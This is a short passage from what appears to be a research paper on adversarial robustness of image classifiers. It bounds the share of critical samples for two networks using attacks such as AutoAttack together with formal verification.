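The true CSR is therefore between 4.42% and 6.68%. The 162 misclassified images are undecided only because the tests used true labels. Repeating the search and verification with the predicted class would probably resolve most of them.

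The stronger search narrowed this range considerably by raising the lower limit to 4.42%. The developers' own attack had left robust accuracy at 96.38%, which would have put the lower limit at 2.00%. Only verification could lower the upper limit.

For the MAN network, AutoAttack shows that at least 43.29% of the images are critical. There is no verification result, so the other 56.71% are undecided and the true CSR could be anywhere from 43.29% to 100%.
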